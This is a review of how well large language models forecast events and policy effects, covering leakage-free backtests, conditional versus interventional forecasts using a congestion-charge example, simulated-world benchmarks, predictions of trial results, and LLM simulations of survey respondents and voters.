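*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different archive, made up of 18 million Reddit posts and comments from 20 forums. Reddit's monthly snapshots never change, so the researchers can choose any date within the archive and hide everything posted later. Access to the posts improved the Brier scores of eight of nine small and medium-sized models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It helped most with sport and awards. It made entertainment forecasts worse, because most of those questions were about whether a given song would reach number one. Most songs don't, but the models read posts by excited fans and changed correct "no" answers to "yes".

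Hindcast has its own selection problem. Ye and colleagues kept a question only if an LLM that had been told the outcome found strong evidence in the archive. The test can therefore show whether a model uses good evidence when it exists, but not how often such evidence will be available. They also balanced the answers, with 106 yes and 110 no, although 83 percent of the original questions had resolved "no". For both reasons, the scores don't show how accurate a model would be on ordinary questions.

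*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an archive with live search. Half of each set of results comes from 20 million news pages saved before 1 July 2026, and the other half comes from the web. An LLM that sees neither the question nor the answer first judges whether each web page could have existed on that date. It rejected 16 percent of 302,561 pages. A more careful second check of 3,087 decisions found 14 pages that should not have passed.

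Because the news archive doesn't depend on the questions, Wang and colleagues can later write new questions for any date it covers. They need to do this because a question set is useless for testing any model trained past the set's date. They wrote some of their first 287 questions with the outcomes visible, so the set isn't entirely free of hindsight. Even so, the results don't look like recall, since without search the best of eight recent models did only slightly better than always predicting 50 percent.

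### Models trained only on old text

The only sure way to keep a model from learning what happened in 2003 is to train it on nothing written after 2002. A few researchers have built models with this kind of cutoff. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. DatedGPT is a series of models, each with a cutoff in a different year.

Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are much less capable. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the ones they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern LLMs. Developers also have to discard any text they can't date reliably, and there was much less digital text in 2002 than there is now. Dating errors would let later information back into the training data.

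Most importantly, a date-limited model is a different model from the official's, so its accuracy on London's charge wouldn't show how well the official's model would do in the next city. A good forecast would still be evidence that LLMs in general can learn something useful about such policies from text.

### London, Stockholm and New York

Transport for London reported that about 18 percent fewer vehicles with four or more wheels entered the zone in the first year. In Stockholm, traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 percent during an initial seven-month trial. New York's transport authority reported a fall of about 11 percent in the first year.

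| City | Start of charge | Fall in traffic | Which models could fairly forecast it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | February 2003 | 18% | Only models trained on text from before the charge |
| Stockholm | January 2006 | 22% | Only models trained on text from before the trial |
| New York | January 2025 | 11% | Models with a cutoff well before 2025, such as gpt-oss-120b (June 2024) and GPT-5.1 (September 2024) |

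New York is the only one of the three that an ordinary LLM could forecast without having read the result. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025, so it is unclear whether the cutoff falls before the charge began on 5 January 2025. If the official follows the stricter rule and counts only events after a model's release, GPT-5.1 is ruled out as well, because OpenAI released it in November 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass, but Anthropic has retired it.

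The official would also have to give the old models news from between their cutoffs and 5 January, preferably from an archive. New York's governor postponed a planned $15 charge in June 2024 and revived it at $9 in November, so the training data of a model with an April cutoff would include only the first plan. Without the later news, the test would partly measure whether the model can predict the price.

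Newer models could forecast from a later date. GPT-5.5 could forecast New York's traffic for the summer of 2026, which leaves a gap of a few months after its cutoff in case the leak that Zhang and Stadie detected is real. But it would already have read about the first year, and predicting that traffic will stay about the same is much easier than predicting the initial drop. GPT-6 Astra, with a cutoff of April 2026, could forecast little more than the end of the 18-month period, which finished in July.

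The official's questions don't fit the real cities perfectly either. One was whether the standard charge would be lower after 18 months than on the first day, which was meant to test whether the council would cut it. For Stockholm the answer is yes, but because the trial had ended and the permanent charge didn't begin until August 2007, a month after the deadline. Another was whether retailers would sue within a year of the first payment. In London the best-known court challenge came from Westminster City Council, which sued and lost before drivers had paid anything.

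Even if a suitable model got all three cities right, three are too few to show that it consistently beats a simple rule. Traffic fell by more than 10 percent in each city, so a forecaster who always gave a 90 percent chance of such a fall would have a Brier score of 0.01 without knowing anything about the cities. A simple rule also predicts the size of the fall fairly well. Using London's 18 percent to forecast Stockholm misses by 4 points, and using the average of the two to forecast New York misses by 9.

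These cities are also famous partly because their charges survived. Voters rejected proposed charges in Edinburgh in 2005 and in Greater Manchester in 2008. Leaving out those two cases is reasonable if the official's council has already decided to go ahead, but it would be a mistake if the official also wants to know whether the charge will ever start.

A better backtest would use dozens of less famous measures, such as parking charges, low-emission zones and bus-fare changes in medium-sized cities. The official would pick them from a list of planned schemes published before any of them began, so that the choice can't depend on how they turned out. All would have to start at least a few months after the model's training cutoff. The official would write the questions for every scheme from one template, calculate the thresholds from earlier traffic or passenger figures, and give the model only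 local news saved before the scheme started. Before scoring, the official could ask the model directly what happened in each city and exclude the cities where it answers correctly.

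## Can models predict what an action would change?

Models can predict what an action would change in some settings. Recent models predict the results of economic trials better than simple averages do, and they lower their forecasts for an epidemic when a prompt mentions a vaccine. There is much less evidence that they can predict the effects of a policy like the car charge. A simulation of its consequences compares a future with the charge to a future without it. The city will experience only one of these futures, so even a perfectly clean backtest can check only half of the comparison.

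### One charge, two probabilities

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome given that another event occurs, for whatever reason. An *interventional forecast* is the probability of the outcome if someone brings that event about, with all else initially unchanged. An official deciding whether to introduce a charge needs the interventional forecast.

The two can differ because cities don't adopt charges at random. Suppose there are 200 cities, and traffic is growing in half of them. Cities with growing traffic are more likely to introduce a charge:

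| Traffic beforehand | Cities that introduce a charge | Chance of heavier traffic in 18 months, with a charge | Chance of heavier traffic in 18 months, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 80 of 100 | 60% | 90% |
| Steady | 20 of 100 | 10% | 30% |

A charge makes heavier traffic less likely in both groups. Yet 48 + 2 = 50 of the 100 cities with a charge have heavier traffic, compared with 18 + 24 = 42 of the 100 cities without one. The conditional forecasts are therefore 50 and 42 percent, which makes the charge look harmful.

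If all 200 cities introduced a charge, 60 + 10 = 70 of them would have heavier traffic, or 35 percent. If none did, 90 + 30 = 120 would, or 60 percent. These percentages are the interventional forecasts, so the charge lowers the risk by 25 percentage points.

Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X) and the interventional probability as P(Y | do(X)). They differ here because they give different weights to cities with growing traffic. Among cities that chose a charge, 80% had growing traffic, so P(Y | X) is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Among all cities, 50% had growing traffic, so P(Y | do(X)) is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

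An official who knows that traffic is growing can avoid this mistake by comparing 60 percent with 90 percent. But a model may infer other things from the fact that a city has a charge. Suppose the official asks, "If the council introduces the charge, how likely is it to cut it later?" Weak councils rarely introduce such charges, so the model might infer that this council has a firm majority. That inference would be reasonable for a journalist watching from outside, but it would mislead a council that has a majority of one and wants to know what will happen if it goes ahead.

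Scott Alexander (2026) gives an example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The Democrats may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad. A forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy if the Democrats win, without knowing how voting for them would affect it.

FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users to choose one tool for questions about how the world might turn out and another for choices they control. It also says that if a forecast is nearly the same with and without a condition, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. That advice is reasonable for predicting but could mislead someone making a decision. If 50 growing cities and 10 steady ones had introduced the charge, the conditional forecasts would have been 52 and 51 percent, even though the effect of the charge would still have been 25 points.

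Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. The forecaster adds other relevant facts to the condition, such as whether traffic was already growing, and changes only the action. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a model. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

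This method works only if the list includes every important fact, even those nobody has measured, and leaves out anything the charge itself changes. A forecaster who compares only cities with equally full buses after 18 months would miss the effect of drivers switching to the bus, which may be a large part of the charge's total effect.

### Why tournaments can't settle the question

A forecasting tournament can score conditional forecasts by cancelling those whose condition doesn't occur. The official could ask forecasters for the chance of heavier traffic if a city introduces a charge, and score only the answers for cities that introduce one.

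But this can reward the wrong number. In the example, half of the cities with a charge have heavier traffic. A forecaster who says 50 percent for each of them gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.2725 for one who gives the interventional answer, 35 percent. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it correctly rewards the better answer to the tournament's question, but the official needs the answer to a different question. Prediction markets have the same problem because they can pay out only on observable events.

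More information about each city reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. A tournament can check forecasts for one city that has a charge and another that doesn't. To estimate the charge's effect from those results, someone still has to assume that the cities were alike in every other way that mattered.

### Rerunning history in a game

In 2017 IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, proposed a way around this problem in a programme called FOCUS. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gives July 2018 as the planned start. The programme studied *counterfactual forecasts*, statements about what would have happened under different circumstances. Analysts make one when they review a failure and conclude that checking their assumptions would have prevented it. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there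 was little research on whether such conclusions were accurate, or whether the lessons people drew from them were usually right.

Nobody can rerun real history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One simulation was the strategy game Civilization V, in which computer players build rival empires. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that later built SAGE wrote a 57-page report on one game, which forecasters read. The Inca were by far the strongest empire in that game by turn 500. One question was whether they still would have been if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could find out by replaying the game many times without the river.

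This question is slightly different from an interventional forecast, because the forecasters already knew how the original game had gone. It is more like asking how London's traffic would have changed without its congestion charge than predicting what a new charge will do to traffic in another city.

Four teams took part. A team of superforecasters came first, with an accuracy score 0.6 standard deviations above that of a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. A team recruited from the general public, using an eight-step procedure that alternated private work with group discussion, came second at 0.37. Ezra Karger, an economist on the superforecaster team, had never played Civilization, though some teammates had. Before reading the report, he took 50 practice games of six players each and counted how often empires reached different sizes.

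The hardest simulation was a pandemic on an invented island. The teams saw data from one county and had to estimate how closing schools early would have affected the whole island. The superforecasters made the most accurate predictions, while epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise them were "way off", according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked on the project. The scores only compare teams, so they don't show how close the superforecasters came to the true effects.

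### A thousand replays

Karger also co-wrote ForecastBench-Sim, which applies the same idea to LLMs. Lee and colleagues run a simulated world to a chosen point and save it. A program then writes a report on the world's current state, the history of its main quantities and the events so far. The model sees only this report and the questions. The researchers replay the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers, and if an event occurs in 300 of the replays, they take its true probability to be 30 percent.

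To test an intervention, they replay the saved world with and without one change. Both sets of replays start from the same point, so no earlier difference between them could have caused the change.

Scoring forecasts against replay frequencies also removes much of the luck. Suppose a model gives 40 percent to an event with a true probability of 30 percent. If the world continued only once, the model's Brier score would be 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't. With 1,000 replays, the researchers can compare 40 percent with 30 percent, for a squared error of 0.01. They call this squared error the *excess Brier score*, which is zero for a perfect forecast.

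An earlier version, from June 2026, scored each question on a single continuation. It included two small pilots, in which Lee and colleagues gave a civilization 500 extra gold or switched its government to a republic. Taking the change into account improved the forecasts of all nine models on average, but they describe the pilots as demonstrations. The November version covers 24 models and three worlds, each testing a different skill.

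### Rare disasters in a simulated city

The first world is Micropolis, the open-source SimCity used in the earlier comparison with base rates. It runs without a mayor, so nobody builds or repairs anything. Lee and colleagues saved each of 15 cities at two points in time and asked about events up to ten game years later. Of the 3,000 yes-or-no questions, 940 were about rare events, meaning those that occurred in at least one replay but in no more than 5 percent of replays.

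Every model overestimated these events. The average true probability was 1.5 percent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. None did better than a constant forecast of 5 percent, although choosing that constant required knowing that all the events were rare. Sixteen of the 24 models beat the base rate from other cities, which didn't rely on that knowledge. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error also depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

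Some overestimation was unavoidable, because the researchers selected the events by true probabilities that the models couldn't see. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but hidden details make a plane crash 1 percent likely in one and 9 percent likely in the other. The best forecast from the reports is 5 percent for both. Only the 1 percent case enters the set of rare events, so the forecast looks too high. But this effect probably can't explain average forecasts as high as 30 percent. A planner who relied on such a model could spend far too much on preventing disasters that were many times less likely than it predicted.

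The models were less useful for predicting quantities such as population and traffic. Only 11 of the 24 beat a simple rule that added the typical change in other cities to a city's current figure.

### Wars and lost cities

The second world is FreeCiv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Computer players ran five civilizations in each of eight games, which the researchers saved at turn 60 and replayed to turn 210. The models' forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities, at 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the base rate from other games.

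The researchers then revealed an event that had happened between turns 61 and 90 and asked the same question again. The event was usually a civilization losing three cities or two civilizations going to war. They calculated the true answer using only the replays in which that event had happened. If a civilization lost three cities in 200 replays and was at war at turn 150 in 120 of those, the right forecast for a war was 60 percent.

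When the news mattered, models changed their forecasts in the right direction between 86 and 94 percent of the time, but by the wrong amount. Averaged over all the questions, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones, and no model beat a base rate that ignored the news. The models did worst when the news concerned the same quantity as the question, for example when they learned that a civilization had lost three cities and had to forecast how many cities it would have later. On these questions, the news made their scores 0.053 worse.

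After the news, the models' average excess Brier score was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the news and then ignored the news would have scored 0.015, so most of the models' error must have come from their original forecasts rather than from how they updated.

These questions also test conditional forecasts, not interventional ones. A civilization that loses three cities was probably weak already, just as traffic may already have been growing in a city that introduced a charge. Taking three cities away from a strong civilization could have quite different consequences.

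Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasting about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. Alexander gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear. The FreeCiv results suggest that newer models grasp the basic idea, since they usually move their forecasts in the right direction, but have trouble judging how much a fact should matter. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

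### A vaccine on day 21

Only the third world, a disease simulator called Starsim, tests interventions. Each of its four invented regions has 5,000 people, who each meet about six others a day. Infections last ten days on average, and nobody dies or catches the disease twice. The regions differ only in how easily the disease spreads.

Models read a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 and by day 60. Another version added one sentence about a vaccine that a quarter, half or 90 percent of the population would receive on day 21. The vaccine cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95 percent.

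All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. On a scale where lower is better and zero is perfect, that forecast scored 2.86, while the models averaged about 0.70. More capable models tended to do better.

Ignoring a vaccine is an easy mistake to avoid, so this is a low bar. Without vaccination the researchers had a stronger baseline, the *SIR model*, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. In its simplest form, the number of new infections per day is

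β × I × S / N,

where I is the number of infectious people, S the number still susceptible, N the whole population and β the rate at which one infectious person would infect others if everyone were susceptible. In one of the regions, β is 0.24. If 1,000 people are infectious and 60 percent of the population is still susceptible, about 1,000 × 0.24 × 0.6 = 144 people catch the disease that day. Repeating the calculation day after day gives a forecast.

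Only 7 of 24 models beat this textbook method, which used no information beyond the report. Several of the others could probably reproduce the equation, since it is in many textbooks, but calculating its results over 40 days is a separate task. A model that can write and run code could do the calculation exactly.

The vaccine scores also don't show how well the models predicted the vaccine's effect. Suppose there would be 2,000 new infections without a vaccine and 500 with it, so the vaccine prevents 1,500. A model that forecasts 1,200 without the vaccine and 500 with it gets a perfect score on the vaccine question, yet its forecasts imply that the vaccine prevents only 700. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores combine the forecast of the epidemic with the forecast of the response. They already replay each epidemic with and without the vaccine using the same random numbers, so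 they could score the difference directly. That score would be more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a vaccination campaign.

### Upper ranges that are too low

Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. In FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8 percent of the time.

The researchers found the same error in real data. They gave 28 models weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine, and asked for forecasts from the start of the season. Counts twenty weeks later exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3 percent of the time on average, and all 28 models set that percentile too low. The 1,339 test cases came from only 35 seasons, and a bad measles year could affect many states at once, so the cases are not fully independent. But an error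 this large in every model is unlikely to be due to chance.

A possible explanation is that both empires and epidemics can grow by a percentage of their current size. A number that doubles every two weeks grows 32-fold in ten weeks, so a forecaster who expects it to rise by the same amount each week will greatly underestimate it. Karger drew a similar lesson from FOCUS, telling Quartz that it is "really hard to predict exponential growth".

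The models' ranges can also be too high. Lee and colleagues cite a result from *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a related study of FreeCiv, in which about half of the treasuries ended below the models' 10th percentile at the longest horizons. The official therefore can't apply a single correction, because the models gave rare disasters too much probability, set the top of their ranges too low for growing quantities, and in this case set the bottom too high.

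### How much do simulated worlds show?

The models had less information than the replays. A saved game contains every detail of the world, while the FreeCiv report is only about 4,900 tokens long, so some of the models' error was unavoidable. The epidemic test is the best evidence that missing information doesn't explain all of the error, because the SIR forecast used the same report as the models and beat most of them.

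Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning setting each model offered. Claude Fable, the most capable model in the test, averaged 424 reasoning tokens per epidemic prompt. In a small check on 200 FreeCiv questions, they raised the setting by one level for seven models. Five improved, but all seven still did worse than always answering 50 percent. That check doesn't show how the models would do with much more time or with the tools that forecasting systems use, both of which helped in the live tournaments.

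The simulated worlds are much simpler than a real city. In Starsim, for example, no retailer can sue and no vaccinated person decides to take more risks. The models may also have learned the rules of SimCity and FreeCiv from their training data, although they can't have seen these particular replays.

The benchmark's rankings have a correlation of 0.90 with those of one real-world benchmark, Metaculus's FutureEval, but only 0.37 with those of another, ForecastBench. Much of the agreement may arise because more capable models do better at most things. After controlling for general capability, the correlation with FutureEval fell to 0.59 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Good results in a simulated world are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a real policy. If a model does poorly there, that is a reason to demand better evidence before relying on it.

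### Predicting the results of trials

Randomized trials also offer real-world tests of interventional forecasts. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so the people who receive it resemble, on average, those who don't. P(Y | X) is then the same as P(Y | do(X)), and the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the treatment's effect. A model can forecast this difference before the results come out.

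In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the analysis plans for economics studies and asked them to predict the effects, without web search. Economists often publish these plans before they analyse a study, to show that they haven't changed their methods to suit the results. The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026, and Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training cutoff.

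The measure of error was the standard deviation (SD) of each outcome. If exam marks have an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. For 21 papers released from May onwards, the average squared errors were:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
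| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39 percent lower than the error from using the average effect in the other papers as the prediction. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than one point on the exam. Part of the remaining error came from the trials, because the result of a trial with few participants can differ from the true effect.

The models also gave sensible ranges. For five of the six, the 80 percent ranges contained between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of results, and wider ranges usually came with larger errors. This is much better than their record on measles, perhaps because most effects in economic trials are small and don't double every two weeks, as measles cases can.

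As one of several precautions against leakage, Vivalt asked the models whether they remembered any results. They reported none for the papers in the sample, although they did for some papers that Vivalt had already excluded. This is limited reassurance, since a model can use a memory without mentioning it. The stronger evidence is that the models still beat the average effect after Vivalt removed the papers they had forecast best, which they were most likely to have seen.

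The sample may have been easier to forecast than the official's problem. It contains studies with detailed plans, and models tended to forecast studies with longer descriptions better. Only about a tenth of the original 14,103 questions remained after matching and screening. Other baselines can also be much harder to beat than an average. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), models trained on the results of behavioural trials beat an ordinary regression on the same data in one of 72 comparisons and lost in 26.

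### Policies that nobody randomized

Governments rarely choose by lottery which cities get a congestion charge, but circumstances sometimes create a comparison nearly as good, called a *natural experiment*. Stockholm's charge ran for seven months, stopped and returned a year later. If traffic fell both times the charge began and rose when it stopped, a coincidence such as a jump in fuel prices would be a less likely explanation than it would be after a single change.

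Another method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in a place with a policy to the change in similar places without it. Suppose traffic falls by 12 percent in a city with a new charge and by 4 percent in comparison cities over the same period. The estimated effect is a fall of 8 percentage points. That estimate is correct only if traffic in the city would also have fallen by 4 percent without the charge.

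Two of the studies Vivalt collected used this method, one on banning phones in schools and the other on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food benefits. They are the closest in the sample to a city charge, but two studies are far too few to show whether models predict the effects of policies as well as they predict the results of trials.

Models may lack the skill to choose a fair comparison. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 744 published studies of real policies to test whether models could reason about interventions and design a suitable study. Leading models struggled, though a system of several cooperating agents did much better. This suggests that the official shouldn't leave the choice of comparison cities to the model whose forecast is under test, although the benchmark doesn't measure whether models can predict a policy's effect.

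An ordinary forecasting record can include interventional forecasts if the question is framed well. Before the charge begins, the official could name five comparison cities and ask, "By how many percentage points will the change in traffic here differ from the average change in those five cities, in the third month?" The model would give a median and a range, which the official could grade with the quantile score. A council planning several charges could get a better test by drawing lots to decide which districts start first.

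A forecast of an action's effect is scored against an estimate of that effect, which can be wrong if the comparison is biased. For example, if drivers avoid a city's congestion charge by going to a neighboring city used for comparison, traffic there will rise and the charge will seem more effective than it is. A forecaster who foresaw this would get the best score by predicting the inflated estimate, not the true effect. Choosing distant cities for comparison would prevent that error, but a rail strike in only one of them could still distort the result.

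## Do simulated people and institutions behave like real ones?

Simulated people often react to a message in the same direction as real people, but they tend to react too strongly and to resemble one another too much. There is less evidence about simulated groups of advisers, and very little about councils, courts or governments.

This question matters whenever models play the people in a scenario. If a model plays the retailers in the city with the car charge, the story reaches a court case because the model generated a decision to sue. The official learns something from this only if real retailers would react similarly.

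### Predicting survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different texts to read and compare their answers to a question. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 of these experiments, all with nationally representative American samples. They gave the model a description of an imaginary participant, the text and the question, and it estimated the participant's answer. The predicted effect of a text was the average estimated answer with the text minus the average without it. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

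Some of the results could have been in GPT-4's training data. But the later journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was doing more than reproducing results from its training data.

The journal version also found that the predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't reveal this error. Suppose three leaflets would raise support for the car charge by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, and a council using the predictions to pick a leaflet would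 pick the best one. But a council that needs 5 more points to win a referendum would wrongly expect that leaflet to be enough.

The model was less accurate outside ordinary survey experiments. In 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which defends such simulations, reports low correlations for field experiments, which test people in everyday settings, and for differences in effects between demographic groups. In separate research on economic field experiments, described in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), LLMs had blind spots about gender, ethnicity and social norms.

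### Agents built from interviews

Another approach is to simulate particular people. For the study now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a model and told it to answer questions as that person.

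The original result attracted a lot of attention. As *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts, the agents reproduced people's answers to a large American survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper and used Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. Their new figures show what a percentage like that means:

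| Source of the predicted answers | Correct answers | Compared with people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from an interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from an interview and a survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

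A score of 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75 percent on this scale. A simulation based only on demographic facts scores barely higher than that, which is a problem for any scenario that describes a player as "a 52-year-old shopkeeper" and little else. The interviews do add information. Even after the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, the agents got 67.1 percent of the answers right.

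The interviews did not help predict how participants played five economic games for real stakes. In one game, they decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the simulations with the most information and 0.28 for a forecast that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money.

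Suing a council is a little like the shared-fund game, because every retailer benefits if the association wins but each would prefer the others to pay for the lawyer. Simulated retailers who are too calculating might never raise the money, even if real ones would chip in out of anger or loyalty. A model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' responses made the opposite error and contributed too much to the fund. An official's simulation could therefore show too few lawsuits with one model and too many with another.

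### When everyone reacts alike

The simulated people also differed from each other too little. When Park and colleagues used only demographic facts, the spread (standard deviation) of the simulated answers was 70 percent of that of the real answers. Interviews and surveys raised it to 87 percent. The simulated people's attitudes also tracked their political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 for the real participants.

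Spread matters because lawsuits tend to come from the angriest shopkeepers. Suppose shopkeepers' anger averages 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2, and anyone above 9 is ready to sue. If anger follows a bell curve, about 23 in 1,000 shopkeepers are ready to sue. If the simulated standard deviation is only 70 percent as large, about 2 in 1,000 simulated shopkeepers are, even though the simulated average is right.

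Too little spread can also exaggerate effects. Researchers often measure an effect with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If a leaflet changes support by 5 points and the standard deviation is 25, d is 0.2. If a simulation reproduces the 5-point change but has a standard deviation of only 17.5, d is 0.29.

That explains only a small part of the exaggeration that Park and colleagues found. Their participants took part in five published experiments, and simulations based on demographic facts overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and surveys reduced the factor to 4.9. Yet the predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, so the simulations were again much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. The number of people a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect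 size, so a trial planned around an effect overestimated by a factor of 4.9 would be about 24 times too small.

In one of the five experiments, the treatment made almost no difference to real people (d = 0.04). Simulations based on demographic facts showed a clear positive effect, and simulations based on surveys showed a clear negative one. Only the simulations that included interviews correctly showed no significant effect. Dividing every simulated effect by a fixed number wouldn't correct the results, because some of the effects don't exist.

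### Differences between groups

A simulation can be roughly right about a whole population but wrong about which groups hold which views. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, had three leading models answer questions from ten U.S. and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models' answers were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was lower for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and shrank them on others.

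The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested surveys of *digital twins*, which are simulations of particular real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

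Park and colleagues' results suggest a reason. Simulations based on demographic facts agreed with the real person 61 percent of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75 percent of the time, so the model was mostly giving its standard answer. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73 percent) than with the standard answer (64 percent).

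The specialised system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. The study measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated results to match the real ones. That share was 4.5 percent for the specialised system and 5.6 percent for a forecast that gave every group the national figure.

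Those questions came from families of surveys that the developers had used in training. On new questions, Ratto's error was 4.7 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5. The two Claude models had a few examples to work from, while Ratto relied on descriptions of each group, which may explain some of the difference. An official who has local survey data should therefore include some in the prompt.

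### What people say and what they do

Many developers check a simulation by comparing its answers with real survey answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether a simulation that matches well also accurately predicts the effects of a message. Li and Ji had three small, older models simulate each of the 59,508 participants in a climate experiment with 11 interventions in 62 countries.

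The models predicted people's answers about as accurately as ordinary regressions did, with average errors of around 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 for the regressions. The models were less accurate about the effects of the interventions, with errors of about 9 points compared with 4. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to real participants' responses. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so where the simulated answers were realistic, the simulated effects were hardly more likely to be accurate.

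Improving the match with real responses could make predictions of intervention effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried different prompts on participants who had received no intervention, as a developer without trial results would have to do. Showing the model examples from similar people gave the closest match for all three models. When they used that prompt to predict intervention effects, the error grew in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

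Part of the problem was that the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11. In one model's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and a prompt based on a psychological theory of values raised it to 0.75. Simulated residents who approve of the charge might similarly give up their cars when real ones would keep driving. Telling the model that actions change less than attitudes did not reliably fix the error.

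### Simulated electorates

Elections offer a clear test because votes are actions and they are counted. Aaru closely matched the result of New York's mayoral primary, but that was one result from one company. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* offers a broader test, comparing synthetic survey data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for the polling averages.

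Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. The 14 races also took place on the same day, and a single national swing could have affected them all. Simulated voters had no advantage over polls in these races, but the figures don't show how the simulations would have done in a race that nobody had polled.

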